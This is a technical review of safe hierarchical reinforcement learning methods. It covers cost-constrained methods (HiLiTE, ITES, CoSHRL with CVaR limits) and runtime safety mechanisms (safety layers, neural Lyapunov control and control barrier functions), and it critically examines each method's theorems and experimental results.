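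The proof requires the agent's behaviour to be ergodic. Under any policy, the agent must be able to get from every state to every other eventually, without visiting them in a fixed cycle. The share of time it spends in each state then settles to a fixed long-run value, and these shares form the steady-state distribution. The average cost accumulated so far at a given state also has a definite value.

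An agent could instead count its cost during the episode and include the remaining budget in its state, as Sootla and colleagues do. The backward value needs no such extra input, but it replaces the count for this episode with an average over episodes. Suppose the ant reaches a corner with a cost of 0 in half of the episodes and 20 in the other half, so the backward value there is 10. If the expected future cost is 15, the estimated total is 25 and the test passes every time. Half of the episodes then end with a cost of 15 and half with 35. The mean is exactly 25, so the agent satisfies the CMDP, but it exceeds the limit in half of the episodes.

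Satija and colleagues also prove that a policy within the limit stays within it after an update, provided the update is small. In any state, the action probabilities may shift by at most

$$\frac{d-J_C(\pi)}{2\,c_{\max}\,T^2}$$

where *c*_max is the highest possible cost of one step and *T* the length of the episode. For an ant with a mean cost of 15 under a limit of 25, and 500 steps at a cost of up to 1 each, this comes to 10/500,000, or 0.00002. Deep reinforcement learning normally makes far larger changes. The allowed change also shrinks to nothing as the policy approaches the limit, which is where the most rewarding policies often lie.

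Satija and colleagues started from random policies, some of which already exceeded the limit, and added a recovery update that only lowers cost. Their agents stayed within the limit for most of training, and did so better than a method based on Lyapunov functions. But in one task, where a simple robot runs round a circle and must stay inside a narrower safe region, some training runs got stuck in a set of unsafe states. The team acknowledges a gap between the steady-state assumption and the implementation. They add that the test is generally stricter than the original limit, so the final policy may get less reward than the best safe one.

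### How HiLiTE keeps the total at the high level

HiLiTE applies the same sum to legs instead of steps. The "current cost" is now the cost of a whole leg, which the agent doesn't know when it issues the subgoal, so the low-level policy's own cost critic has to predict it:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\overleftarrow{V}^{\,h}_C(s_t)+V^{\,h}_C(s_t)-V^{\,l}_C(s_t)\Big]\;\le\; d$$

Here *h* marks the high-level estimates and *l* the low-level one, and the average is over the states where the high-level policy chooses a subgoal. For example, an episode might have four legs that cost 6, 8, 5 and 4. At the start of the third leg, the backward value is 6 + 8 + 5 = 19 and the forward value is 5 + 4 = 9. Both include the third leg, so the formula subtracts 5, giving the correct total of 23.

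The low-level policy is trained without a cost limit. Pankayaraj and Varakantham give it a positive reward for reaching the subgoal and zero otherwise, and train it to maximise *Q^l* − λ*Q_c^l*, the predicted reward minus the weighted predicted cost. They dropped the usual distance reward because an agent can collect much of it without reaching the subgoal. The weight λ doesn't depend on how much of the limit remains, so the low-level policy weighs cost the same way whether the agent has used little of the limit or most of it. Only the high-level policy can use what remains of the limit to take a higher-cost shortcut, by choosing different subgoals.

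### The assumptions behind HiLiTE's proofs

Backward values need a steady state, and in a hierarchy each level's steady state depends on the other's, because the high-level policy determines where legs start and the low-level policy determines where they end. Pankayaraj and Varakantham prove that both levels have a unique steady state under two assumptions. One, which they call finiteness, is that every leg ends after a finite number of steps, wherever the agent is by then. A time limit on each leg ensures this.

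The other assumption, homogeneity, is harder to satisfy. It requires the starting points of legs to follow a mixture of the steady-state distributions of all possible high-level policies. In practice, legs start wherever the current high-level policy has led the agent. If that policy never sends the ant behind the wall, no legs start there. Pankayaraj and Varakantham describe the assumption as common in the theory of episodic tasks, where an agent with a single starting state might otherwise never reach some states.

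Given both assumptions, the agent keeps returning to every state it can reach. If a leg lasts at most *T*_max steps and visits a given state with probability α, the expected time until the next visit is at most *T*_max/α. With legs of 20 steps and a 1% chance per leg, that is 2,000 steps, or four episodes in the ant maze. A state visited in one leg in ten thousand could take 200,000 steps to recur, so although the theory guarantees an average cost for it, the agent may need a long time to collect enough data to estimate that cost.

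The proof also assumes that where a leg ends is independent of how long it takes, given the starting state and the subgoal. Near the wall the two are closely linked, because an ant that rounds the tip reaches the subgoal after perhaps 15 steps, while one that gets stuck uses all 20 and ends up somewhere else.

Pankayaraj and Varakantham conclude that HiLiTE inherits the safety guarantees of the single-level method, but the single-level theorem assumes that the environment doesn't change. For the high-level policy, the low-level policy is part of the environment, and it changes with every round of training. The theorem doesn't bound the effect of those changes. Moving the decisions to the high level does relax the bound on updates. With 25 choices that each cost up to 20, the formula allows a shift of 0.0004, twenty times as much as before.

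HiLiTE also depends on accurate estimates. Pankayaraj and Varakantham argue that backward values work poorly for single-level agents on long tasks because the agent applies the test at every step. If the estimates are wrong early on, the test confines the agent to a region from which it can't solve the task. A hierarchy shortens the sum from 500 steps to 25 legs, which should make it easier to learn. But it also adds a third estimate, and the errors may not cancel. In the four-leg example, if only the low-level critic were wrong and estimated 9 instead of 5 for the third leg, the total would be 19 instead of 23. The agent would overestimate the danger of the leg but underestimate the danger of the episode, because the leg's estimate is subtracted from the total.

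### HiLiTE in three small worlds

Pankayaraj and Varakantham compared HiLiTE with the single-level backward value method, a single-level method based on Lyapunov functions, and a hierarchical agent with no constraint. Stepping on a hazard incurred a cost of 10 in every task.

The Four Rooms task uses a grid adapted from the work on Safe Option-Critic. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1,000, but the short route is full of pits, so a cost limit of 30, equal to three pits, forces the agent to find a longer route. HiLiTE earned as much reward as the unconstrained hierarchical agent and stayed within the limit. Neither single-level constrained method met the limit.

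The Grid task rewards planning, since the agent gets 5,000 if it picks up a key before going to the goal and 1,000 if it goes straight there. Under cost limits of 60 and 90, both single-level methods were safe but earned much less than HiLiTE. HiLiTE came close to the unconstrained agent's reward with either three or seven subgoals to choose from.

In the Puddle task, the agent moves through a continuous space. The single-level backward value method failed to reach the goal once the constraint applied. The Lyapunov method did better at first but exceeded the limit, and once its cost fell within the limit, it stopped reaching the goal. HiLiTE reached the goal more often at a cost below the limit. Pankayaraj and Varakantham give the limit as 20 in the text but as 30 on the plots, so it is unclear whether the limit allowed two steps in a puddle or three.

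These results show that a hierarchical agent can stay within a cost limit in tasks where single-level agents either exceed it or stop making progress. They are weaker evidence that backward values are the reason. The experimenters placed the subgoals by hand, which gave the hierarchical agents useful waypoints that the single-level agents didn't have. HiLiTE's low-level policy is also penalized for cost. An agent with the same subgoals and low-level penalty but no high-level test might have done as well, but Pankayaraj and Varakantham didn't include one. They report training curves without a table of final costs, so it is hard to judge by what margin HiLiTE met the stricter limits.

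### What the ITES constraint leaves out

ITES also compares a predicted cost with the limit. In the June 2026 preprint, Gorbov and colleagues write the constraint and the update of the multiplier as

$$Q_c^h(s,s_g,g)\le d,\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+Q_c^h(s,s_g,g)-d\big)$$

The critic predicts discounted cost from now until the end of the episode, but *d* is the limit for the whole episode. Suppose the limit is 25, the ant has already incurred 20, and the critic predicts another 15. The prediction is below 25, so the test passes and λ falls by 10, or to zero if it was below 10, even though the episode is on course for a total of 35. The test should compare the predicted 15 with the remaining 5.

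Apart from the discounting, the constraint as written is right at the start of an episode, because the ant hasn't yet incurred any cost, but it gets looser with every violation. Suppose the ant incurs cost at a steady rate, for a total of 40. The future cost is 40 at the start, 20 halfway through and 0 at the end, which averages 20. If the updates use states from throughout the episode, as training from stored experience normally does, λ will tend to fall even though the ant exceeds the limit of 25 by 15 every time. At a steady rate, the total could approach 50 before λ began to rise. Discounting makes the predictions even smaller.

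Gorbov and colleagues nevertheless report mean costs within the limit in both ant mazes, including 183 under the W-shaped maze's limit of 200. Most of this safety may come from ITES's fixed-weight penalties on unsafe subgoals and unsafe movements, which apply even when λ is zero, so the results don't show that the constraint works. Replacing *d* with the amount that remains would correct the update, but unless the high-level policy also received that amount as an input, it would still choose the same subgoal at the same place whatever had happened earlier.

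### Limiting the worst episodes

HiLiTE and ITES both limit an expected cost, which allows bad episodes as long as good ones make up for them. Lu and colleagues give the example of an electric car on a motorway. An owner wants the chance of running out of charge to be low, and a route that is fine on average can't promise that. They limit conditional value at risk instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)\le d$$

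*R* is the total reward of an episode, *C* is its total cost, and CVaR_α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. CVaR_α equals the mean cost when α = 1 and approaches the cost of the worst possible episode as α approaches 0.

Expected costs are easy to share among legs because they add up. If two legs have expected costs of 3 and 4, the route has an expected cost of 7. CVaR doesn't add up in this way. Take two independent legs that each cost 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The worst 10% of outcomes for one leg all cost 10, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10. Adding the two legs suggests 20 for the route. But both legs go wrong together only 1% of the time. The total is 20 with probability 0.01, 10 with probability 0.18 and 0 with probability 0.81, so the worst 10% of journeys consist of the 1% that cost 20 and another 9% that cost 10:

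$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}=\frac{0.01\times 20+0.09\times 10}{0.1}=11$$

Under a limit of 15, an agent that added the two figures would reject an acceptable route. The error grows with the number of legs. For ten such legs, the separate figures add up to 100, but the correct figure is about 28. An agent therefore can't divide a CVaR limit by giving each leg a number. It has to combine the full cost distributions of all the legs, an operation called convolution.

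The combined distribution is correct only if the legs are independent. If the same wet floor makes both legs dangerous on the same days, they go wrong together 10% of the time, and the true figure is 20. An agent that assumed independence would estimate it at 11 and accept the route.

### How CoSHRL searches for a route within the limit

CoSHRL learns cost distributions at the low level and combines them at the high level. The low-level policy learns to travel between pairs of nearby points picked at random across the map. It receives a reward of −1 per step, so the negative of its value, −*V*, is the number of steps to the local goal. CoSHRL leaves cost out of this training, so the policy takes the shortest way even through a hazard. A separate network learns the policy's total cost as a list of probabilities for a fixed set of possible totals, for example 70% for no cost, 20% for a cost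 of 1 and 10% for a cost of 2.

The high level is a search algorithm with nothing to train. It builds on RRT*, a standard path planner that grows a tree of points outwards from the start (the letters stand for rapidly exploring random tree). In each round, the search

1. picks a random new point close to the existing tree and finds the points of the tree near it;
2. connects the new point to whichever neighbour gives the shortest route from the start, provided that the route's cost is within the limit;
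3. checks whether any other neighbour would now have a shorter route through the new point, again within the limit, and if so reconnects it;
4. records the route if the new point is near the goal.

To check a connection, the search follows the tree back to the start, combines the cost distributions of all the legs on the way, and computes the CVaR of the result. If the CVaR is over the limit, the search rejects the connection. Because each check covers the whole route so far, no leg needs its own share of the limit. Cost can't be negative, so adding more legs can't bring a route back under the limit, and rejecting it early never rules out a route that would have met the limit.

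When the search ends, the low-level policy follows the best recorded route from waypoint to waypoint. It will cross any hazard that lies directly between two waypoints, so a safe route needs enough waypoints to lead the agent around hazards. Only a tight cost limit pushes the search to find these waypoints.

### What the theorem covers

Lu and colleagues state that the search is asymptotically optimal with constraints. As the number of sampled points grows without bound, the reward of the best route found approaches the best possible reward with probability one, and whenever the search stops, the route it returns is within the cost limit. The result assumes that −*V* is the true length of the shortest path around obstacles. It also assumes that there are routes slightly different from the best one that keep a little clearance from the walls and have almost the same reward and cost. Finally,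 the search must consider neighbours within a large enough radius.

The second half of the guarantee follows from the check, but it covers only predicted cost. If the low-level network underestimates the cost of a leg, the agent can exceed the limit on a route that passed the check.

The first half is harder to reconcile with the published algorithm. The tree keeps only the shortest route within the limit to each point, and that route may use up part of the limit that the agent needs later. Suppose the limit is 25 and two routes lead from the start to a point B, one with 40 steps and a cost of 20, the other with 60 steps and a cost of 5. The search keeps the shorter route. If the only way from B to the goal adds a cost of 10, the search rejects it because the total would be 30. The longer route would have reached the goal at a total cost of 15, but the tree no longer contains it. Planners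 for this kind of problem usually keep several routes to the same point, one short and others with lower costs. Lu and colleagues' assumptions don't obviously rule out this kind of failure, so it would be unwise to rely on the theorem where hazards come one after another.

### CoSHRL under fixed and random costs

Lu and colleagues tested CoSHRL in a two-dimensional maze with walls and two hazards. They compared it with SORB, which also plans over learned distances but ignores cost, with a goal-conditioned agent that has no planner, and with two single-level constrained methods, SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC. The agent without a planner reached the goal in fewer than 20% of runs, and the two constrained methods did so in about 0%.

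With a fixed cost of 1 per step in a hazard, CoSHRL reached the goal in nearly all runs under limits of 4, 7 and 10, and exceeded those limits in 4%, 6% and 6% of runs, respectively. It also found shorter routes than SORB, even though SORB had no cost limit. This probably reflects differences between the two planners more than it reflects safety.

In a second experiment, the cost of each hazardous step was 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the CVaR limit was 10. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

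| | Runs over 10 | Path length | Cost, worst 10% of runs | Cost, worst 50% | Cost, worst 90% | Cost, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSHRL, α = 0.9 | 16% | 47.83 | 14.67 | 10.20 | 8.47 | 7.90 |
| CoSHRL, α = 0.5 | 11% | 48.58 | 13.22 | 9.20 | 7.31 | 6.68 |
| CoSHRL, α = 0.1 | 7% | 48.60 | 12.11 | 8.86 | 7.06 | 6.47 |
| SORB | 30.5% | 52.98 | 15.14 | 11.54 | 8.97 | 8.06 |

The agent met its limit at α = 0.9, where the worst 90% of runs averaged 8.47, and at α = 0.5, where the worst half averaged 9.20. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth averaged 12.11, about a fifth over the limit. Lu and colleagues call this a slight violation and attribute it to the network's fixed list of possible costs, which cuts off the long tail of the distribution. That tail matters most at low α, so the method is least accurate where a user is most concerned about safety. Even so, the strictest setting reduced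 the share of runs over the limit to 7%, from 16% at the loosest, and lengthened the average path by less than one step.

The random costs suit the method because the environment draws each one separately, so the legs are nearly independent. Convolution would underestimate the risk from a hazard that is bad everywhere on some days and harmless on others, but the experiment doesn't include one.

In the third test, the agent sees only first-person images of a clover-shaped labyrinth built on ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. It has to cross a central area with a hazard and very little safe floor. Under cost limits of 0, 4 and 8, CoSHRL reached the goal in more than 95% of runs and exceeded the limit in 2%, 4% and 5% of runs, respectively. SORB and the agent without a planner incurred a cost above 8 in over half of their runs. The agent in this labyrinth moves a fixed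 distance in one of four directions, which is much easier than controlling the ant's eight joints.

### Changing the limit without retraining

Lu and colleagues used the same low-level policy for every limit. The policy learns how to get from one point to the next, and the cost network learns how much cost that policy incurs on the way. Neither depends on the limit *d*, which is used only to check each connection. To change the limit from 4 to 10, or to move the goal, a user only has to rerun the search. In a Lagrangian method, by contrast, the weight on cost shapes the policy throughout training, so the finished policy suits one limit. HiLiTE's high-level policy also trains under a particular limit.

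The same property would help when an agent incurs more cost than planned during an episode. CoSHRL plans its route before the agent moves, using the full limit. If the agent has incurred a cost of 20 by the third waypoint, the rest of the original plan may exceed the total limit of 25. Searching again from that point with a limit of 5 would correct this without retraining the agent. Lu and colleagues mention recomputing routes for new limits and starting points, but they don't test this mid-episode.

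The drawback of this flexibility is that CoSHRL's cost limit has no effect until training is over. The low-level policy practises all over the map without regard for cost, so it walks through hazards whenever they lie on the shortest path. The plan also relies on this policy to reach each waypoint. Lu and colleagues assume a high success rate and say that the policy can recover from a failed action, although it may need more steps. Beside a hazard, those extra steps can add cost, which the predicted distribution includes only if similar failures occurred in training.

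## What keeps the agent safe on the way to a subgoal?

CoSHRL's low-level policy takes the shortest path to each waypoint, even through a hazard, so the agent is safe only if the planner places the waypoints so that these paths avoid hazards. Other methods control the movement itself. Some correct each action just before the robot carries it out, some keep the robot inside a region around its target, and others compute a safe path for it to follow. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) similarly proposes a safety shield that operates beneath the policy making long-term decisions for an electricity network.

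Most of these methods aim to prevent violations at every step instead of limiting the total cost. They also need knowledge that the ant in the maze doesn't have, such as a continuous measure of danger, a map of the hazards, or equations for how the robot moves.

### Correcting one action at a time

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, had systems such as data-centre cooling in mind, where temperatures must stay below a threshold even while the agent is learning. They assume that the agent can measure a safety signal, a continuous quantity such as temperature or closeness to a wall, which must stay below a bound at every step. A small model predicts the signal one step ahead:

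$$\bar c(s')\approx \bar c(s)+\sigma(s)^{\top}a$$

Here *c̄*(*s*) is the signal now and *c̄*(*s'*) is the signal after the action. The vector σ(*s*) holds a sensitivity for each component of the action, meaning how much the signal rises when that component rises by one. A neural network computes the sensitivities from the state, so they can differ between states, but within any one state the prediction is a linear function of the action.

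The safety layer sits between the policy and the robot. It takes the policy's proposed action *a*₀ and finds the closest action that keeps the predicted signal within the bound:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\tfrac12\lVert a-a_0\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar c(s)+\sigma(s)^{\top}a\le \bar c_{\max}$$

Because the constraint is linear, this problem has an exact solution that takes a few multiplications:

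$$\lambda^*=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\bar c(s)+\sigma^{\top}a_0-\bar c_{\max}}{\sigma^{\top}\sigma}\right),\qquad a^*=a_0-\lambda^*\sigma$$

Suppose a robot chooses its eastward and northward speeds, and each step lasts half a second. It is 0.8 metres east of its starting point, and a danger strip begins at 1 metre. The signal is the robot's eastward position, so the current value is 0.8, the bound is 1 and the sensitivity is (0.5, 0). The policy proposes (1, 0), full speed east, which would take the robot to 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, or 0.3 over the bound. Dividing this excess by σᵀσ = 0.25 gives λ\* = 1.2, and the corrected action is (1 − 1.2 × 0.5, 0) = (0.4, 0). The robot moves 0.2 metres and stops at the edge of the strip.

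The correction removes only the part of the movement that raises the signal. If the policy had proposed (1, 0.3), the layer would have returned (0.4, 0.3), and the robot would have kept moving north along the edge.

The formula is exact when at most one constraint forces a change. A robot in a corner may have to respect two walls at once, and the layer then has to solve a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. Dalal and colleagues suggest treating the smaller of the two wall distances as a single signal, although they report that corners caused no trouble in their tests. They also tried an ordinary network that took both state and action as inputs. It corrected unsafe actions but needed gradient descent at every step and careful tuning, and it could settle on a solution that was only locally best.

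### How far one step of foresight goes

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in four simulated tasks. In two, the agent set a ball's velocity to keep it near a moving target, in one dimension or three. In the other two, it fired a spaceship's thrusters to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Crossing the boundary ended the episode. They ran DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, ten times on each task and evaluated the agent throughout training. With the safety layer, no evaluation episode ended in a violation.

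Penalising the agent for approaching the boundary worked much worse than the safety layer. Dalal and colleagues tried six widths for the penalty zone, and at every width a significant share of episodes ended in violations. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept crashing before finding it.

The count of zero excludes violations that occurred while collecting data to fit the model. Before reinforcement learning began, an agent took random actions for 1,000 episodes per task, and each episode ran until the time limit or until the ball or ship crossed the boundary. Dalal and colleagues compare ending an episode at the boundary to a backup controller taking over in an industrial plant. A robot without a backup would have its accidents during this data collection, before the layer existed.

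More accurate predictions didn't always make the layer safer. The model fitted the data better when the agent repeated one random action for a whole episode than when the agent drew a new action at every step, but the resulting layer performed worse. Dalal and colleagues conclude that variety in the data matters more than a low prediction error.

The linear formula predicts that the signal will stay the same if the action is zero. That is correct for the ball, which stops when its commanded velocity is zero, but a spaceship keeps drifting with its engines off. The layer commands reverse thrust only after the ship has crossed the bound. Dalal and colleagues therefore set the bound 0.05 short of the real wall, in a corridor of width 1, which left room to brake. A faster or heavier ship would need a wider margin, which the designer has to work out.

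A safety layer can also use predictions that cover more than one step. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, describes a variant called the Unrolling Safety Layer, which replaces the linear model with a cost critic. It moves the proposed action in the direction that most reduces the critic's prediction of future cost. A drifting ship could then start braking well before the wall, because the critic has learned that drifting leads to a crash. But the critic learns from the agent's experience during training, which must include some crashes, and the correction no longer has an exact solution.

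### Safe HIRO

*Safe Robot Navigation Using Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Schmoeller Roza, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) adds a safety layer to a hierarchical agent, a method now called Safe HIRO. HIRO's goals are relative to the robot's position, so a fixed rule updates them as the robot moves. For example, a goal five metres east becomes four metres east once the robot has moved one metre towards it. The low-level policy proposes an action towards the goal, and the safety layer corrects it if necessary before the robot carries it out.

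In simulation, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues found that this agent retained its performance better than a constrained single-level agent while staying in the safe region. *Safe and Efficient Operation with Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Schmoeller da Roza, Roscher and Günnemann, 2023) reports the same pattern for a design that separates planning from control and applies the constraints only at the lower level. Prioritising safety reduced the performance of the single-level policy but not of the hierarchical one.

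The C-shaped wall suggests why. If the goal lies straight through the danger strip, the layer keeps cancelling the forward movement, so the robot stays safe but gets stuck at the edge. A high-level policy can learn that this subgoal earns no reward and choose one to the side instead.

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a hierarchical agent of this kind whose high-level policy learns to choose subgoals that earn reward and rarely trigger the layer. The survey also notes that the layer predicts only one step ahead, so it can't enforce constraints that depend on a long sequence of actions, and that its guarantee is only as good as the cost model.

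A safety layer complicates HIRO's relabelling of old experience, because some of the actions the robot took came from the layer rather than the policy. Suppose the policy headed east and the layer turned the robot north along the strip. If the agent stores the corrected actions, relabelling may replace the goal with one to the north. If it stores the proposed actions, the new goal will fit the policy's eastward actions but not where the robot ended up.

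The safety layer also needs a signal that changes gradually, which a cost that is always either 0 or 1 doesn't provide. Gorbov and colleagues could therefore compare Safe HIRO with ITES only on a car task whose cost depends on the distance to the walls.

### Keeping the robot in a region around its target

A one-step correction doesn't show whether the robot will overshoot its subgoal several steps later. Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system settles down, can answer that. A Lyapunov function *V* gives every state a number with three properties:

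$$V(s_o)=0,\qquad V(s)>0\ \text{ for } s\neq s_o,\qquad V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)<0$$

The state *s_o* is the target, where the robot should come to rest. Since *V* falls at every step, a robot that starts with *V* = 3 can never reach a state where *V* is 4. All the states with *V* below some constant therefore form a region of attraction, which the robot can enter but not leave. If no hazard overlaps this region, a robot inside it will reach the target without touching a hazard.

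Engineers usually derive *V* from equations of motion. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation*, learn it from experience instead. They train the low-level controller and a network for *V* together, on ground without hazards. Another network predicts the value of *V* after each possible action, and the controller is rewarded for lowering it as well as for getting closer to the target. *V* describes the controller better when the two are trained together. In 100,000 sampled transitions per robot, *V* was positive and falling in 97.1% to 99.7% of cases, compared with 93.5% to 99.4% when they fitted *V* to a finished controller.

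A standard planner, RRT, supplies waypoints that avoid the hazards on a map. A monitor then guides the robot between waypoints. At every step it

1. tries possible targets along the line from one waypoint to the next;
2. computes *V* for the robot's current state relative to each target, and looks up the radius of a circle on the floor that encloses the matching region of attraction;
3. discards the targets whose circles touch a hazard;
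4. gives the controller the remaining target with the largest circle.

Large circles let the robot move fast, and small ones slow it down in narrow gaps. *V* depends on the robot's whole state, including its speed, so a robot arriving too fast can get a larger circle than a slower robot at the same spot. This guards against the overshoot that a subgoal made only of coordinates can't prevent. Computing the circles takes time, so Xiong and colleagues calculate a table of radii in advance and always round *V* up to the next entry, which can only enlarge the circle.

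### Violations with and without the monitor

Xiong and colleagues tested four simulated robots on maps of three sizes: 4 × 4 with 8 hazards, 8 × 8 with 32 and 16 × 16 with 128. Entering a hazard ended the episode. They mainly compared their method with a controller that learned to avoid hazards through a penalty in its reward. This controller received the positions of the eight nearest hazards and followed waypoints from the same planner. The table gives the percentage of 100 episodes that ended in a violation, followed by the percentage that reached the goal.

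| Robot | Small map, penalty | Small map, Lyapunov | Medium map, penalty | Medium map, Lyapunov | Large map, penalty | Large map, Lyapunov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeper | 27 / 73 | 1 / 99 | 67 / 33 | 1 / 99 | 83 / 15 | 3 / 97 |
| Point | 8 / 72 | 4 / 96 | 33 / 41 | 5 / 95 | 45 / 9 | 6 / 94 |
| Car | 41 / 59 | 0 / 100 | 82 / 18 | 0 / 100 | 98 / 2 | 2 / 98 |
| Quadruped | 18 / 77 | 5 / 95 | 35 / 41 | 4 / 96 | 44 / 10 | 8 / 92 |

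With the Lyapunov method, violations averaged 2.5% on the small map and 4.8% on the large one. With the penalty, they averaged 23.5% and 67.5%. The success and violation rates for the Lyapunov method always add up to 100%, so every failure was a violation rather than a timeout.

Adding a planner without a monitor could make a robot less safe. CPO, the constrained single-level method, had a violation rate of 9% with the quadruped on the small map, mainly because the robot never got far. Following the planner's waypoints raised the rate to 36% on the small map, and from 9% to 59% on the large one. Xiong and colleagues attribute the increase to the waypoints leading the robot past more hazards.

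The experiment doesn't show how much the monitor contributes, because the controllers also differed in how they were trained. Xiong and colleagues didn't run the Lyapunov controller along the same waypoints with the monitor switched off, which would have isolated the monitor's effect.

The remaining violations show that a learned Lyapunov function lacks the guarantee of a proven one. A robot is certain to stay in its region only if *V* falls at every step, but for the car, *V* didn't fall in up to 3% of sampled transitions. The circle around each region may also be too small, because its radius comes from a numerical search that can miss the region's farthest point. Yet the car had the fewest violations despite having the smallest share of transitions that satisfy the conditions, so that share is a poor guide to safety on the map.

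The more cautious controller was slower in most tasks. On the large map, the quadruped took an average of 881 steps to reach the goal, compared with 505 under the penalty-trained controller. The car was slightly faster with the cautious controller, averaging 1,574 steps compared with 1,678. These averages cover only successful runs, and the penalty-trained car had only two.

### Dependence on the map

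Both the planner and the monitor have to know where the hazards are and need enough open space for the circles. This method appears as Lyapunov-RRT in the comparison with SPEIS, where it did well among round hazards but usually crashed in the harder corridor tasks, possibly because a corridor barely wider than the vehicle has little room for a circle.

A related system, *HiSaRL* (Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan, 2022), copes with some errors in the map. It gives the robot 16 distance sensors and trains a policy that shifts the waypoints when the readings disagree with the map. The planner rejects any waypoint whose region of attraction contains an obstacle, and neighbouring regions overlap. If the robot leaves one region without entering the next, a shield sends it back to the last waypoint it reached.

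In *HiSaRL*, Xiong and colleagues also attacked the system by adding misleading noise to the controller's inputs or actions. A robot drove between obstacles and would hit one if it strayed 30 centimetres from its path. With noise on the controller's inputs alone, the robot stayed within 15 centimetres of the path. Corrupted inputs first caused a collision when the noise reached 4 centimetres, affected 60% of the steps and also distorted the inputs to *V*, which the shield uses to decide whether the robot is still in its region. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the learned function gives no verifiable guarantee and that the system handles only one robot among stationary obstacles.

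### Control barrier functions

A Lyapunov function draws the robot towards a target. A control barrier function only keeps it out of danger and leaves it free to go anywhere else. The designer writes a function *b*(*s*) that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative in unsafe ones, for example the distance to a wall. The robot must follow known equations of motion of the form

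$$\dot s=f(s)+G(s)\,a$$

where *ṡ* is the rate at which the state changes, *f* describes how the robot moves on its own and *G* describes the effect of the action. Then *b* is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the robot has an available action that satisfies

$$\nabla b(s)\cdot\big(f(s)+G(s)\,a\big)+\kappa\big(b(s)\big)\ge 0$$

The first term is the rate at which *b* changes. The function κ is zero at zero and increases with *b*, so *b* may fall quickly when the robot is far from the boundary but must stop falling once the robot reaches it. If *b* is the distance to a wall in metres and κ(*b*) = 0.5*b*, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 4 metres away, 0.5 from 1 metre away, and zero at the wall. A robot that starts in the safe set and always obeys the condition stays in the set.

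For a robot that controls its acceleration, the condition as written isn't enough, because the action doesn't immediately change the distance or the speed. Engineers keep differentiating *b* until the action appears, then apply a similar condition to the result. This approach is called a high-order control barrier function. For the drifting spaceship, the new condition would account for its speed and require it to brake in time, provided that the equations are right and the thrusters are strong enough.

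### HMARL-CBF and its guarantee

Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, use barrier functions in a hierarchy that controls many vehicles at once. The high-level policy gives each vehicle a skill, which is an option with a time limit. The vehicle then chooses its action at each step by solving a quadratic program, which in its simplest form is

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{a,\,e}\;&\;a^{\top}Ha+F^{\top}a+\phi_e^{\top}e\\ \text{subject to}\;&\;\nabla b_j\cdot(f+Ga)+\kappa_j(b_j)\ge 0\quad\text{for every neighbour } j,\\ &\;\dot V+\eta\le e\end{aligned}$$

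Each nearby vehicle or obstacle adds one barrier constraint. The last line uses a Lyapunov function *V* to draw the vehicle towards the end of its skill. It includes a slack variable *e*, so the vehicle may violate it with a penalty. The barrier constraints have no slack, so if safety and progress conflict, the vehicle sacrifices progress.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the program instead of replacing it. A network takes the vehicle's surroundings as input and sets *H*, *F* and the strength of κ. Training can therefore make the vehicle approach others more boldly or keep a larger distance, but it can't remove a barrier constraint. Ahmad and colleagues calculate how the solution changes with these settings, so the network can learn from the reward in the usual way.

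They claim that this design guarantees safety at every step, during training as well as deployment. Their theorem says that if the vehicles satisfy every barrier constraint, they execute their skills safely. That follows directly from the theory of barrier functions, and the difficulty lies in meeting its conditions:

- The equations of motion must be correct. Ahmad and colleagues point to robust barrier functions as a way to allow for errors in the model.
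- Each vehicle must observe the neighbours that matter, because the program includes only the ones it can see.
- Every constraint must hold when it first appears. A vehicle that comes into view already too close violates this assumption.
- The quadratic program must have a solution at every step.

The theory also assumes continuous time, but a computer updates the action only at intervals. In MetaDrive, the driving simulator used for the traffic tests, each step lasts 0.2 seconds. A car travelling at 15 metres per second therefore covers 3 metres between decisions, and nothing checks the condition during that time.

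Ahmad and colleagues tested the method in five traffic layouts, where vehicles with random starting points and destinations crossed each other's paths, and in a set of simpler tasks with distance sensors. When a vehicle in MetaDrive arrived or crashed, it stayed in place for two seconds as an obstacle, and a new one appeared immediately to keep the traffic flowing. They report a "success/safety rate" of at least 95% and call it near perfect.

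That rate is high for dense traffic, but a guarantee at every step should mean no safety failures. Success also requires a vehicle to reach its destination, so a rate of 95% doesn't mean that 5% of vehicles crashed. But in MetaDrive, Ahmad and colleagues count a vehicle as failed when it crashes or leaves the road, which suggests that the theorem's conditions don't always hold in the simulator. The high-level policy's reward also includes a penalty whenever *b* is negative, which would never happen if the guarantee always held.

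### Planning the whole path

A trajectory optimiser chooses a complete path that meets the safety constraints, so it can find a way around an obstacle, whereas a barrier function only restricts the next action. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) uses a trajectory optimiser as the middle layer of a three-layer agent. The high-level policy outputs parameters for the optimiser, such as a subgoal. The optimiser plans a safe path towards the subgoal, and a trajectory-following module chooses the actions that keep the robot on the path.

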